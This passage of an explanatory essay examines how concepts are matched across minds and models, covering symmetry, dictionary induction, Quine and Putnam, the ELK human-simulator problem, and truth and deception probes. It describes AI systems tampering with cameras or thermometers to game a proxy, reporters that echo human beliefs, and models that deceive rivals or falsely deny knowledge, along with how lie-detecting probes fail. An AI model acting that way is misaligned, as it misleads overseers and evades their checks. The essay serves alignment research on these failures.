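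Models of atoms provide some evidence on the other side, because their agreement is hard to attribute to everyday human culture. Machine-learned interatomic potentials predict the energies of atoms and the forces between them, so they don't learn from photographs or web pages. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports that seven leading models of this kind organise atomic environments in very similar ways, despite differences in their design and data. The researchers lined the models up using atomic environments chosen as anchors, so this wasn't a blind match. The models also have much the same task, and scientists chose their data.

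How far we can rely on the agreement depends on its cause. If it comes from human data, it may still help people find their concepts in a model trained on those data. But we would have less reason to expect it to last in a system that later learns mainly from its own experiments, or through sensors unlike ours.

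## Structures that can be matched in more than one way

Even if Alice's and Bob's concept systems have exactly the same relational structure, that structure may not determine which of Bob's items corresponds to which of Alice's. A symmetrical structure can be matched to a copy of itself in several ways, all of which preserve the relations equally well.

### Counting the perfect matches

An *automorphism* is a rearrangement of a structure's items that leaves every relation unchanged. Every structure has at least one, because leaving every item in place counts.

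Suppose Alice has the concepts north, east, south and west, related by the angles between them. Neighbouring directions are 90 degrees apart and opposite ones are 180, so the four concepts form the corners of a square. Bob has four unlabelled items with the same table of angles. There are 24 ways to pair his items with Alice's concepts, and eight of them preserve every angle. Alice's north can go with any of Bob's four items. Her east must then go with one of the two items 90 degrees from that one, which determines the matches for south and west. In half of the eight matches, turning clockwise in Alice's system corresponds to turning anticlockwise in Bob's.

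A square also has eight automorphisms: four rotations, counting the one by 0°, and four reflections. Whenever a perfect match exists, there are as many perfect matches as automorphisms. Let $f$ be a perfect match from Alice's items to Bob's. If $S$ is an automorphism of Alice's structure, then applying $S$ and then $f$ gives another perfect match, because neither step changes any relation. Conversely, let $g$ be any perfect match. Applying $g$ and then the inverse of $f$ rearranges Alice's items without changing any relation, so $S=f^{-1}\circ g$ is an automorphism and $g=f\circ S$. Each perfect match therefore comes from exactly one automorphism.

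Only one match remains if both systems also include a fifth concept, the direction of the sea, which is 20 degrees south of east. This direction is 20 degrees from east, 70 from south, 110 from north and 160 from west. It is the only one of the five with no other at 90 degrees to it, so Bob's item for the sea can be identified. Each compass point is at a different angle from the sea, so those angles identify Bob's other four items.

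The fifth concept has to be in the right place, though. If the sea lay exactly to the southeast, there would be two perfect matches, because swapping south with east and north with west would leave every angle the same. Adding "up" instead would leave all eight matches, because it is at right angles to all four compass points.

A large system can have many perfect matches that still agree on most of its concepts. Suppose a system of a thousand concepts contains ten pairs whose members could trade places without changing any relation, and has no other symmetries. Each pair can swap independently, which gives $2^{10}=1{,}024$ perfect matches, all of which agree on the remaining 980 concepts. So a particular concept can be identified from the structure exactly when no automorphism moves it.

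### Colours, mirror images and opposites

Hues form a circle that runs from red through yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. If they were evenly spaced and similarity were the only relation between them, Alice's red could match any of Bob's hues, and the rest could follow in either direction. One reversed match would swap red with green and leave yellow and blue unchanged. The full range of colours is less regular, partly because the strongest yellows are much lighter than the strongest blues. Since Kawakita and colleagues blindly matched most colours between people and GPT-4, the two sets of ratings must have shared enough irregularity to favour the right match over a rotated or reversed one.

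Left and right are harder to tell apart, because a mirror image preserves all distances. For example, the distances between corresponding points are the same on a left glove and a right one.

Opposites have a similar problem. If a scale runs in even steps from very bad to very good, reversing it preserves the distance between any two steps. A reversed match would be worse than a random one for someone who wants a machine to pursue the good end.

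Knowing how common things are can break some of these symmetries. Swapping the two outcomes of a fair coin leaves their probabilities unchanged, which is why the miswired camera's log looked perfect by every measure of information. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, swapping the outcomes changes their probabilities, so only one match preserves them.

In *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) extend the result about automorphisms to continuous spaces. Here, a symmetry must preserve both the distances between data points and the density of the data in each region. They prove that if two models represent the same data smoothly, give each data point a different representation and agree on the distances between data points, then the perfect matches between the models' internal spaces correspond exactly to the symmetries of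 the data.

Syrota and colleagues illustrate this with data on the surface of a sphere. If the data cover the sphere evenly, every rotation and reflection is a symmetry. If the data concentrate around one point, rotations about the axis through that point are still symmetries. Adding a smaller cluster elsewhere leaves only one reflection, and adding a third cluster away from the mirror plane removes that too. They then rotated the sphere by 60 degrees and tried to recover the rotation from 2,000 points drawn before it and another 2,000 drawn separately after it. For the data with three clusters, their method came within 5 degrees of the true rotation. For the even sphere and the single cluster, the error stayed large however many of the points they used for the matching.

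When both sides had the same 2,000 points in a different order, the method recovered the rotation exactly, including for the even sphere. A random sample from an even sphere is slightly uneven, and here both sides had the same unevenness.

### Near-symmetry

A structure can be matched wrongly even if it isn't exactly symmetrical. Suppose the sea is 43 degrees south of east, close to southeast, but Bob measures it at 46 degrees. If we score each match by its squared differences in angle, as before, a lower score is better. The right match scores 36, but the wrong match that swaps south with east and north with west scores only 4. If the sea were at 20 degrees and Bob made the same three-degree error, the right match would still score 36, but every other match would score more than 2,700.

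Syrota and colleagues found a clear case of near-symmetry in photographs of celebrities' faces. They trained several image models on the same photographs and tried to match pairs of models, using a different set of photographs for each model. The match succeeded in 28 of 35 attempts. In the failed attempts, the method ranked a face's mirror image first 87 to 99 per cent of the time, and the face itself first at most 11 per cent of the time.

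This happened because a large collection of faces looks almost the same after a left–right flip. The mirror match preserves the distances between faces and nearly preserves how common each kind of face is. Without known matches, these failures would be almost impossible to tell from successes. Of the ten attempts that failed when comparing only the distances between pairs of faces, three succeeded when each face's overall spread of distances was also compared.

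### Where dictionary induction fails

The longest record of blind matching comes from attempts to build bilingual dictionaries from word embeddings. In 2018, the adversarial method of Conneau and colleagues seemed to do this without any known translations. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) tested it on more languages and compared it with a simple method that starts by assuming that words spelled the same in both languages are translations. The table shows the percentage of test words for which each method's top choice was a correct translation.

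| From English to | No known pairs | Starting from identical spellings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 |
| Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 |
| Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 |

More text didn't help with Finnish, even when Søgaard and colleagues used a collection of 1.7 billion words. The method could partly match Finnish and Estonian, getting 30 per cent right when translating from Estonian to Finnish. Even for English and Spanish, accuracy fell to nearly zero when the texts came from different fields, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents, or when different algorithms produced the two sets of embeddings.

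Symmetry probably isn't the main cause of these failures, which can also happen because the structures differ. Søgaard and colleagues linked frequent English nouns to their nearest neighbours, did the same for the Spanish translations, and compared the two networks. Only one of ten samples had the same pattern of links in both languages. When no perfect match exists, the best imperfect one may be wrong. *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces* (Patra, Moniz and colleagues, 2019) found that the distances in two languages' embedding spaces agree less when the languages are more distantly related.

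Another cause is that the search gets stuck on a poor match. For Finnish, Greek and Estonian, about one run in ten did roughly as well as Turkish, and the runs differed only in their random starting point. Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018), in *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?*, removed the differences between languages by matching English to English. They trained five embedding algorithms on two separate samples of Wikipedia. When both sides used the same algorithm, blind matching was right more than 99 per cent of the time. When the algorithms differed, it was right 0 per cent of the time, even though a method given 5,000 known pairs found a linear map that was at least 96 per cent accurate. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the blind search got stuck on poorer matches.

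Later methods were more reliable but still failed often. *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?* (Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues, 2019) tested the most robust method available on 15 languages, in every combination and both directions. The method makes its first guesses at translations by comparing each word's sorted list of similarities to all the other words in its language. For example, "two" should be about as similar to "three" and "cat" as the German "zwei" is to "drei" and "Katze". In 87 of the 210 cases, the results were close to zero in all five runs. Starting from 500 to 1,000 known translations gave better results in every case and never failed.

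*IsoVec* (2022) rewards similarity between the two embedding spaces during training, to make their structures more alike. For newer text models, *mini-vec2vec* reports that failures were extremely rare and that even the failed runs were right about 90 per cent of the time. Better search and more similar training can therefore solve many of the problems that stopped the early methods, but neither helps when two matches fit equally well.

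### Quine, Putnam and Newman

Some philosophers have argued that structure leaves much more freedom than a count of symmetries suggests. Quine's argument uses *proxy functions*, rules that assign each thing a different thing to stand in for it. It runs as follows:

1. Choose a rule that gives every thing its own proxy. A rabbit's proxy, for example, could be the whole universe except that rabbit.
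2. Reinterpret every name so that it refers to the proxy of the thing it used to name.
3. Reinterpret every predicate so that it applies to the proxies of the things it used to apply to. "Rabbit" now applies to proxies of rabbits, and "hops" to proxies of things that hop.
4. "This rabbit hops" is then true in exactly the same circumstances as before, and so is every other sentence, including those that people check by looking.

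Whole sentences therefore still correspond to the same observations, even though every word in them refers to something else. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which interpretation is correct.

Hilary Putnam's *permutation argument* is similar. The philosopher Jody Azzouni notes that Putnam always began with the constraints that people might expect to fix reference. Theoretical constraints determine which sentences of a theory must be true, and operational constraints connect sentences to observations. Putnam then rearranged the objects that the words refer to. In PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument*, a short summary of the debate, the word "cat" then applies to cherries.

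Putnam's own example reinterprets the words in "a cat is on a mat". If a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words keep their usual meanings. In all other situations, they refer to things that make the sentence false. The reinterpreted sentence is true in exactly the same possible situations as before, although "cat" refers to cherries in some of them. Putnam proved that one can do the same for a whole language at once. Unlike Quine, he found the result absurd. He blamed metaphysical realism, the view that the world's objects exist independently of our minds and that even an ideal theory of them could be false.

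Max Newman made a related objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell's claim that people can know only the structure of the external world. Isaac (2019) explains the argument in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*. In logic, any set of pairs counts as a relation. For example, a spoon, the Moon, a sneeze and Belgium have the structure of a compass if we call the spoon and the Moon opposites, the sneeze and Belgium opposites, and every other pair neighbours. Any collection with the right number of members can be given any structure in this way, so if we know only that some relations give the world a certain structure, we know little more than how many things it contains.

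Russell accepted the force of the objection in a letter to Newman. He replied that people could perceive at least one relation directly, so they knew which relation it was as well as its structure.

### Which relations count

Quine, Putnam and Newman all allow the relations to change along with the things they relate. If we could redefine the angles between Bob's items after choosing a match, all 24 pairings of the four compass points would be perfect. With the sea included, there would be 120 perfect matches instead of one. A matching method doesn't allow this, because it uses Bob's representations to calculate the distances between his items before searching for a match.

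Isaac argues that asking whether two structures match makes no sense until someone specifies which relations the match must preserve. For example, the whole numbers and the fractions can be paired one to one, so the two collections are the same size. But no pairing preserves their order, because another fraction lies between any two fractions, while no whole number lies between 2 and 3. Giving the fractions a new order copied from the whole numbers wouldn't show that they already had that order.

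A match between fixed tables of distances is therefore evidence, because it can fail, as it did between people with typical colour vision and people with red–green colour blindness. A Newman-style match can't fail as long as both sides have the same number of items. Matches between fixed tables would also become impossible to fail if researchers relabelled a network's states until they got the structure they wanted. Putnam relied on this kind of labelling in another argument. He divided a physical system's history into states and labelled them afterwards to argue that any such system runs any simple program. Isaac objects that the labels create the structure instead of revealing it.

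Someone still has to choose the relations. In *Putnam's Paradox*, David Lewis replied to Putnam that some relations are more natural than others, whatever anyone chooses. Isaac thinks the restriction on relations comes instead from how people investigate, including the measurements and mathematics they have available, and that relations don't need the special status Lewis gives them. If so, whether two systems match can depend on a choice of relations that the systems themselves don't determine.

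The choice of distance can have a large effect. Syrota and colleagues matched models of handwritten digits trained with different assumptions about how their internal variables are distributed. They identified the right image 15 per cent of the time when they found the initial match from ordinary distances between representations, and 96 per cent of the time when they instead measured how much the picture changes between one representation and another. The second distance depends on pixels, which both models learn to reproduce, so the match relied on more than the relations within each model.

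Fixing the relations also doesn't fully answer Quine. We could apply the same proxy function to what Alice's concepts refer to and to what Bob's refer to, without changing the match between their representations. Even if we assume that Alice's "north" refers to north, Bob might live on another planet where the sea happens to lie in the same direction. Their concepts would match perfectly in exactly one way, but Bob's "north" would refer to a direction on his own planet.

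### Irregularity

One reply to the problem of symmetry is that rich concept systems are too irregular to be symmetrical. Syrota and colleagues prove a version of this. If a distribution of data has a symmetry, an arbitrarily small bump at a point that the symmetry moves will break it, as long as there isn't a matching bump where the point ends up. And if a distribution has no symmetries, a small enough change can't create one. In this sense, almost any smooth distribution of data can be matched perfectly in only one way.

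But an irregularity too small to measure doesn't help identify the right match in practice. Faces aren't perfectly symmetrical, yet the method still confused them with their mirror images. The irregularities also have to be the same in both systems. An irregularity found only in English makes English less symmetrical, but it also makes English harder to match with Finnish.

Training can also remove irregularity. Some common methods push a model's representations towards an even spread over a sphere, the most symmetrical arrangement in the earlier example. Two models could then have all the same distances between representations, and every rotation of the sphere would still give an equally good match. Using distances defined by the data can avoid this, but only if those distances are available for both models.

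### Sensors and actions

Sensors and actions can connect some items directly to the world, which is how de Blanc's method avoided matching the corridor backwards. In the compass example, if Bob has a magnetic sensor that activates one of his four items when he faces north, only two of the eight matches remain. If he also has a command that turns him clockwise, only one match remains.

Putnam anticipated an appeal to causes and answered that the word "causes" can be reinterpreted like any other. This answer is less convincing for a sensor, which responds to a magnetic field whatever anyone means by "causes". Isaac gives the example of the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who knew that nerves carry signals from the eye to the visual cortex but not which features of a scene its cells respond to. They showed cats spots of light and other images without success, until a slide slipped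 in the projector and a line moving across the screen made a cell fire. The feature had to affect the cell through the eye, so they couldn't just invent one to fit the cell's activity.

This reply helps less when the two systems have different sensors, as with Alice's photographs and Bob's infrared images, because their inputs connect their concepts to the world at different points. Concepts like money or fairness are only indirectly connected to sensory input, so identifying them still depends on their relations to other concepts.

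Even a direct connection doesn't settle what a concept is about. Bob's sensor responds to the magnetic field around it, so the item it activates could stand for geographic north, magnetic north or just the field inside the sensor. Where the two norths coincide and there is no iron nearby, the sensor's readings would be the same under all three interpretations.

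## Concepts that agree on the data and differ outside it

Many pairs of concepts, such as magnetic and geographic north, can agree on nearly all the available data and still lead to different actions in a new situation.

### A thermometer and a candle

Suppose a room is hot on half of all days and cold on the other half. A thermometer with only two readings, "hot" and "cold", is right 99 per cent of the time in both cases. Call the room's temperature $T$ and the reading $R$. Someone who knows the reading still needs a little more information to be sure of the temperature:

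$$H(T\mid R)=-0.99\log_2 0.99-0.01\log_2 0.01\approx0.081\text{ bits.}$$

The figure is the same in the other direction, so the temperature and the reading count as one variable under a translation theorem whose error terms allow a tolerance of 0.1 bits.

Now suppose someone holds a candle under the thermometer's bulb every day. The reading is always "hot", but the room is still hot on only half the days. The reading now carries no information about the temperature, and $H(T\mid R)$ rises to 1 bit. If we write $do(R=\text{hot})$ for an intervention that sets the reading to "hot", then

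$$P(T=\text{hot}\mid R=\text{hot})=0.99,\qquad P(T=\text{hot}\mid do(R=\text{hot}))=0.5.$$

Lighting a stove in the room has a different effect, because the reading follows the temperature 99 per cent of the time. Each variable predicts the other equally well in the original record, so the record alone can't show this difference or establish that temperature drives the reading.

Designers who want a machine to keep a room hot could point it at the variable for temperature or the variable for the thermometer reading. The first version runs the heater. The second may instead use a candle to warm the thermometer, which takes less fuel. While the heater is the machine's only tool, both versions behave in almost the same way, so a test won't easily distinguish them until a candle is available.

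A better thermometer doesn't solve the problem. Even if the reading had matched the temperature on every day in the record, which would make the conditional entropy exactly zero, a candle under the bulb would still make the two differ. Including a few days with a candle in the data helps little, because conditional entropy is an average and rare days hardly affect it, even if they are the ones that matter most. If someone warms the bulb on one day in a thousand, the conditional entropy rises only from 0.081 to 0.084 bits, which is still within the tolerance.

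### Equivalent under which distribution?

Conditional entropy is an average over a probability distribution, so two variables are informationally equivalent only relative to that distribution. A new situation or an intervention can change the distribution.

If the distribution of cases changes only mildly, we can limit how often two concepts will disagree. Suppose two yes-or-no concepts disagree in 1 per cent of cases, and no case becomes more than ten times as likely as before. Then they disagree in at most 10 per cent of cases under the new distribution. But this gives no useful limit if the new distribution includes cases that had zero or almost zero probability under the old one, because the concepts could then disagree every time.

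Natural latents and condensation both compare two agents' latents under a shared distribution. If this distribution often includes the results of warming the thermometer's bulb, the temperature and the thermometer reading are no longer interchangeable. So the theorems become more useful when the shared predictions cover more kinds of situation, including what would happen after various actions, but they still guarantee nothing about situations those predictions leave out.

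A machine that searches for good plans can also create cases where the two concepts disagree. If it searches for the easiest way to get a "hot" reading, it may find one that leaves the room cold. Such disagreements may therefore be more common than they would be by chance.

### Two reporters with the same training record

The vault with the diamond has a similar problem. In their report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano and colleagues consider adding a *reporter* to the system that predicts the camera's footage. The reporter uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. To train it, people answer questions about simple scenarios in which a weak AI runs the vault. They can follow everything that happens, and any tampering is obvious. The hope is that the reporter will also answer correctly when a stronger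 AI does things people can't follow.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human ones and uses them to answer the question.
- The *human simulator* takes the actions and the video, including the predicted footage, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

Both reporters give the same answers in the training scenarios because people's beliefs about those scenarios are correct. Training compares only the answers, so it cannot distinguish the two reporters. Suppose a stronger AI then finds a plan that removes the diamond and leaves a perfect picture of it on the camera. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. If the system uses the human simulator's answers to choose plans, a plan that successfully tampers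 with the camera gets a good score.

Mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse. When a person gets a scenario wrong, the human simulator repeats the mistake, so it fits the data better than the direct translator does. The same can happen in the room example. If the person labelling the days as hot or cold relies on the thermometer, its reading fits all her labels, while the temperature fits only 99 per cent of them. Collecting more labels this way would strengthen the evidence for the wrong variable.

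The human simulator is also a problem for attempts to match two models by structure. A later ARC post, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, warns that a search for any mapping from the AI's model to the human's may find the simulator. This mapping translates the observations correctly and then fills in the human's latent variables by reasoning as the human would. These latents have the right relations to the observations and to each other because the human's model supplies those relations. The mapping would therefore pass a structural test, even though it ignores whatever else the predictor has inferred about the diamond.

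More cameras or other sensors would make tampering harder. Christiano and colleagues recommend having many, but don't want to rely on them because a sophisticated enough plan might fool them all. They assume that the predictor and the human both reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables linked by probabilities. A real AI would be much messier, but they want a training method that works even in the worst case, so one possible failure is enough to reject a method. They don't claim that ordinary training would produce the human simulator, only that nobody has a good argument that it wouldn't.

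Some proposed remedies penalise complex reporters. Another rewards reporters whose answers vary more, but Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that a human would consider consistent with the video. Its answers then vary with the predictor's state but don't report what the predictor has inferred.

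### Looking for truth without labels

Researchers can test ideas like these on language models, which can write things that conflict with information inside them. One way to look for that information is with a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input. If a probe could detect whether the model represents a statement as true, people could consult the probe instead of trusting what the model writes.

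In an influential early paper, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do this without telling the probe which statements were true. They reasoned that truth has a logical structure that few other features share. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and one of them must be. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations that has this structure.

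CCS takes yes-or-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals, and makes two texts from each, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". It feeds both to the model and records the activations. The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is whether the texts end in "yes" or "no". CCS removes this difference by subtracting each set's average from the activations in that set.

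The probe then gives each text a number between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that its answer is true. Write $p(x_i^+)$ for the "yes" version of question $i$ and $p(x_i^-)$ for the "no" version. Training minimises

$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\underbrace{\big[p(x_i^+)-(1-p(x_i^-))\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}}+\underbrace{\min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}\Big).$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 every time would satisfy it, so the confidence term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. For example, if the probe gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no", the consistency term is 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the total is 0.25.

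Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten sets of questions. It answered an average of 71.2 per cent correctly across five language models, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Asking the models directly got 67.2 per cent, after an adjustment for models that favoured one answer. A probe trained with the correct answers got 83.7 per cent.

They also put absurdly wrong answers at the start of the text to encourage the models to keep answering wrongly. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS was still 83.8 per cent accurate. The probe seemed to have found knowledge that the model wasn't expressing. However, starting with correct answers had a similar effect, so the added text may simply have confused UnifiedQA instead of prompting it to say things it represented as false.

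The CCS loss also doesn't determine which of a probe's outputs means "true". A probe that gives 1 to every true statement and 0 to every false one has zero loss, and so does a probe that does the opposite. The same kind of symmetry lets a scale from bad to good match its own reversal. Burns and colleagues measured accuracy using whichever assignment scored better, which depends on knowing some of the answers.

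They suggested breaking the symmetry with the word "and". If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The group that contains the joined statement must then be the false one. This should work if the model also represents whether such combinations are true, although they didn't use it in their evaluation.

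### Why consistency isn't enough

Choosing between true and false resolves only a small part of the ambiguity. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the CCS conditions perfectly.

Take the feature $h(q)$, which is 1 if a question contains an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. Define a probe by

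$$p(x_i^+)=h(q_i),\qquad p(x_i^-)=1-h(q_i).$$

The two numbers always add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too. This probe has the lowest possible loss and answers every question by counting letters.

Their other theorem starts from any probe and any set of answers we want it to give. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one, we replace both of its probabilities, $p$, with $1-p$. This reverses the answer but leaves the loss on that question, and therefore the total loss, unchanged, once we correct the confidence term so that it treats 0 and 1 alike. The true–false symmetry therefore applies to each question separately. For ten questions, there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible sets of answers, and each can be given by a probe with the same loss.

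The theorems don't show that CCS will learn a useless feature. A CCS probe can only combine activations in a simple way and might be unable to count letters. What it learns in practice depends on which features stand out in the activations and on how the search proceeds. Burns and colleagues had found that truth often stands out, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when something else stands out more.

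They asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. Without the extra words, CCS and two simpler methods that also used no labels had identified sentiment well. With them, accuracy fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The simpler methods mostly sorted the texts by the extra word, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100 per cent accuracy. The CCS probes differed from one another only in their random starting values.

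A less artificial version added a sentence giving the opinion of someone called Alice, which was positive or negative at random. All three methods then mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the text. Both explanations fit all their data, so we can't tell whether the probes found anything about Alice's opinion.

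In another test, Alice never gave her opinion of the text in question, but earlier examples showed that she answered correctly except about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answers she would give about companies, and correct answers about everything else. A researcher who checked such a probe only on animals and films would conclude that it detected the truth.

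The anti-capitalist Alice mostly did not affect the two simpler methods. She also did not affect the results for T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. In the earlier test, she had to state her opinion five times before the effect became clear in this model. The failures therefore depend on the model and the text. But one of the simpler methods, principal component analysis, often made the same predictions as CCS even though it ignores logical structure. In the original experiments, it scored 70.1 per cent against 71.2 for CCS. This suggests that much of CCS's success came from pairing "yes" and "no" texts, which makes truth stand out, and not from its logical conditions. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also notes that after CCS removes the difference between "yes" and "no", the most prominent remaining feature need not be knowledge.

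Adding more logical conditions would exclude "Banana" and "Shed", which have no sensible rules for "and" and "or". It wouldn't necessarily exclude a person's beliefs, because if Alice's opinions are consistent, they satisfy all the same rules as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because this helps predict what those people and groups write.

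### Truth and deception probes since 2025

Later researchers have mostly trained probes with labels. Some are truth probes, and others are meant to detect whether the model is lying. Researchers often score these probes by *AUROC*, which for a lie detector is the chance that it gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A score near 0 means the detector almost always gives the honest answer the higher score.

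Labels remove the symmetry between true and false. Probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained on honest and deceptive instructions scored 0.96 to 0.999 on other kinds of strategic deception. But a label can coincide with more than one feature of the training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how much difference this can make.

In Jayabahu's game, a language model's instructions contain a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit, and the model should give allies the correct value and rivals the opposite one. The model answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting a particular letter.

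When the user is an ally, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so we can't tell whether a probe trained only on allies detects the truth or the expected answer. When the user is a rival, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for detecting one is exactly 1 minus its AUROC for detecting the other. Jayabahu calls this complete overlap of labels *perfect aliasing*.

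The table shows how well probes ranked the true bit when the user was a rival. One was trained only on allies and the other on both allies and rivals.

| Language model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
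| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive rivals | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded with other training settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that Gemma still represented the true bit, although the score of 0.006 alone might suggest that it had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. In the bottom two rows, the model gave every rival the same answer whatever the secret bit was, and the probe trained on allies mostly tracked the truth. So the overlap between two labels in the training data doesn't determine which one a probe will follow where they differ.

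Jayabahu gave Llama various sets of instructions to deceive rivals and trained a separate probe on the ally trials for each set. In a held-out test for one set, the probe trained on that set and a probe trained on another set were both right about every ally. On the same rival trials, the two probes scored 0.080 and 0.986, so it was impossible to tell from their perfect scores on allies that one would fail on rivals.

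The game is simple, and its text states the secret bit, so a probe may be reading only a copy of the input. When models had to infer the bit, none of those tested reliably deceived rivals. Training on both kinds of user also gave the probes about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu didn't keep the results that would show how well the probes did on held-out allies. The experiment shows that the truth can still be present when a probe gets it backwards, but not that perfect aliasing caused the failures other researchers have reported.

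Other overlaps come from the way researchers write their examples. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on one subject, such as geography, and tested it on others. All the texts that asked for lies began with the same role-play, while all the honest ones were short, direct questions. *Rift* concedes that the probe may have learned to recognise the role-play. Testing the probe on other subjects doesn't check for this, because the role-play stays the same.

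Writing style can mislead a probe too. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports scores of at least 0.998 on ordinary examples, but they collapsed when the style changed. Training on several styles restored the average score to between 0.979 and 0.983, even on new styles. This is good evidence that varying an irrelevant feature during training can stop a probe from relying on it, provided someone has thought to vary it.

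Deception may also be too varied for one probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes for particular types of deception, but the probe trained for a type was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases. Several types were easy for many probes to detect, which suggests the probes partly share a general signal of deceptive intent.

The hardest lies to detect are those that use the same words as an honest answer. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studies examples from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four language models. In one part of the collection, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although earlier tests show that they do. On these lies, the benchmark's standard probe for Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.12, much worse than guessing. The result depends on the layer probed. A similar probe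 at the middle layer ranked the lies well, but it flagged none of them at the benchmark's usual threshold.

Al Zami and colleagues derived directions differently, by asking each model to play honest and deceptive characters and taking the difference between its average activations for the two groups. Adding characters who pretend not to know things improved the score on the false denials, but mainly because the new direction responded to the wording of a denial. Of Llama's 139 lies in this part of the benchmark, 125 were denials of knowledge, so checking only for a denial scored 0.916 without using the model's activations.

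They then compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." At Llama's middle layer, no character-based direction scored above the range for random directions.

To find something closer to knowledge, they had an AI assistant, Claude Opus, write 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and followed each with the same denial. The difference in activations between the two sets gave a direction that distinguished lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. This comparison still didn't isolate knowledge completely, because a program given only the text could tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95 per cent of the time. The direction might therefore partly reflect the questions' topics or wording. With a later set of more closely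 matched questions, that figure fell to 86 per cent, and the resulting direction passed all the tests set in advance.

This work has not yet produced a dependable lie detector. Al Zami and colleagues evaluated six detectors at thresholds where they wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the honest answers in each set. Every detector caught fewer than half the lies on every model.

### When a model represents both concepts

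A capable model may avoid some of these confusions because it has learned from enough different situations. To predict what happens when someone warms a thermometer with a candle, it needs separate variables for the temperature and the reading. The same applies to a real diamond and a fake one, or to what is true and what Alice believes. If the model represents the difference, it has two latents, and people only have to choose the right one.

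The experiments partly support this defence. In Jayabahu's Mistral model, one probe found the true bit perfectly and another found the letter the model was supposed to give, with a score of 0.975. In the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment, Chinchilla's activations clustered by the extra word and, less clearly, by the review's sentiment. Both kinds of information were present even when the unsupervised methods found only one.

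But having two latents doesn't show people which one they want. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* explains this with the concept of a tree. People use some mental procedure to decide whether something is a tree, and a good enough fake can fool it. Learning that procedure, mistakes included, helps a model predict human behaviour or writing, because people treat a convincing fake as a tree until they discover otherwise. Whether something really is a tree is less useful for predicting what they will do. "Really a tree" may not even have a precise definition, if it means what people would conclude after unlimited study.

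A model that predicts the physical world is more likely to represent real trees, and its concept of them might be easy to translate into ours. The post's author considers this one of the better reasons for optimism, but expects easy translation to become less likely as models grow more capable and their concepts move further from human ones. Telling the model that we mean real trees doesn't solve the problem, because we would still need to know how it interprets "real".

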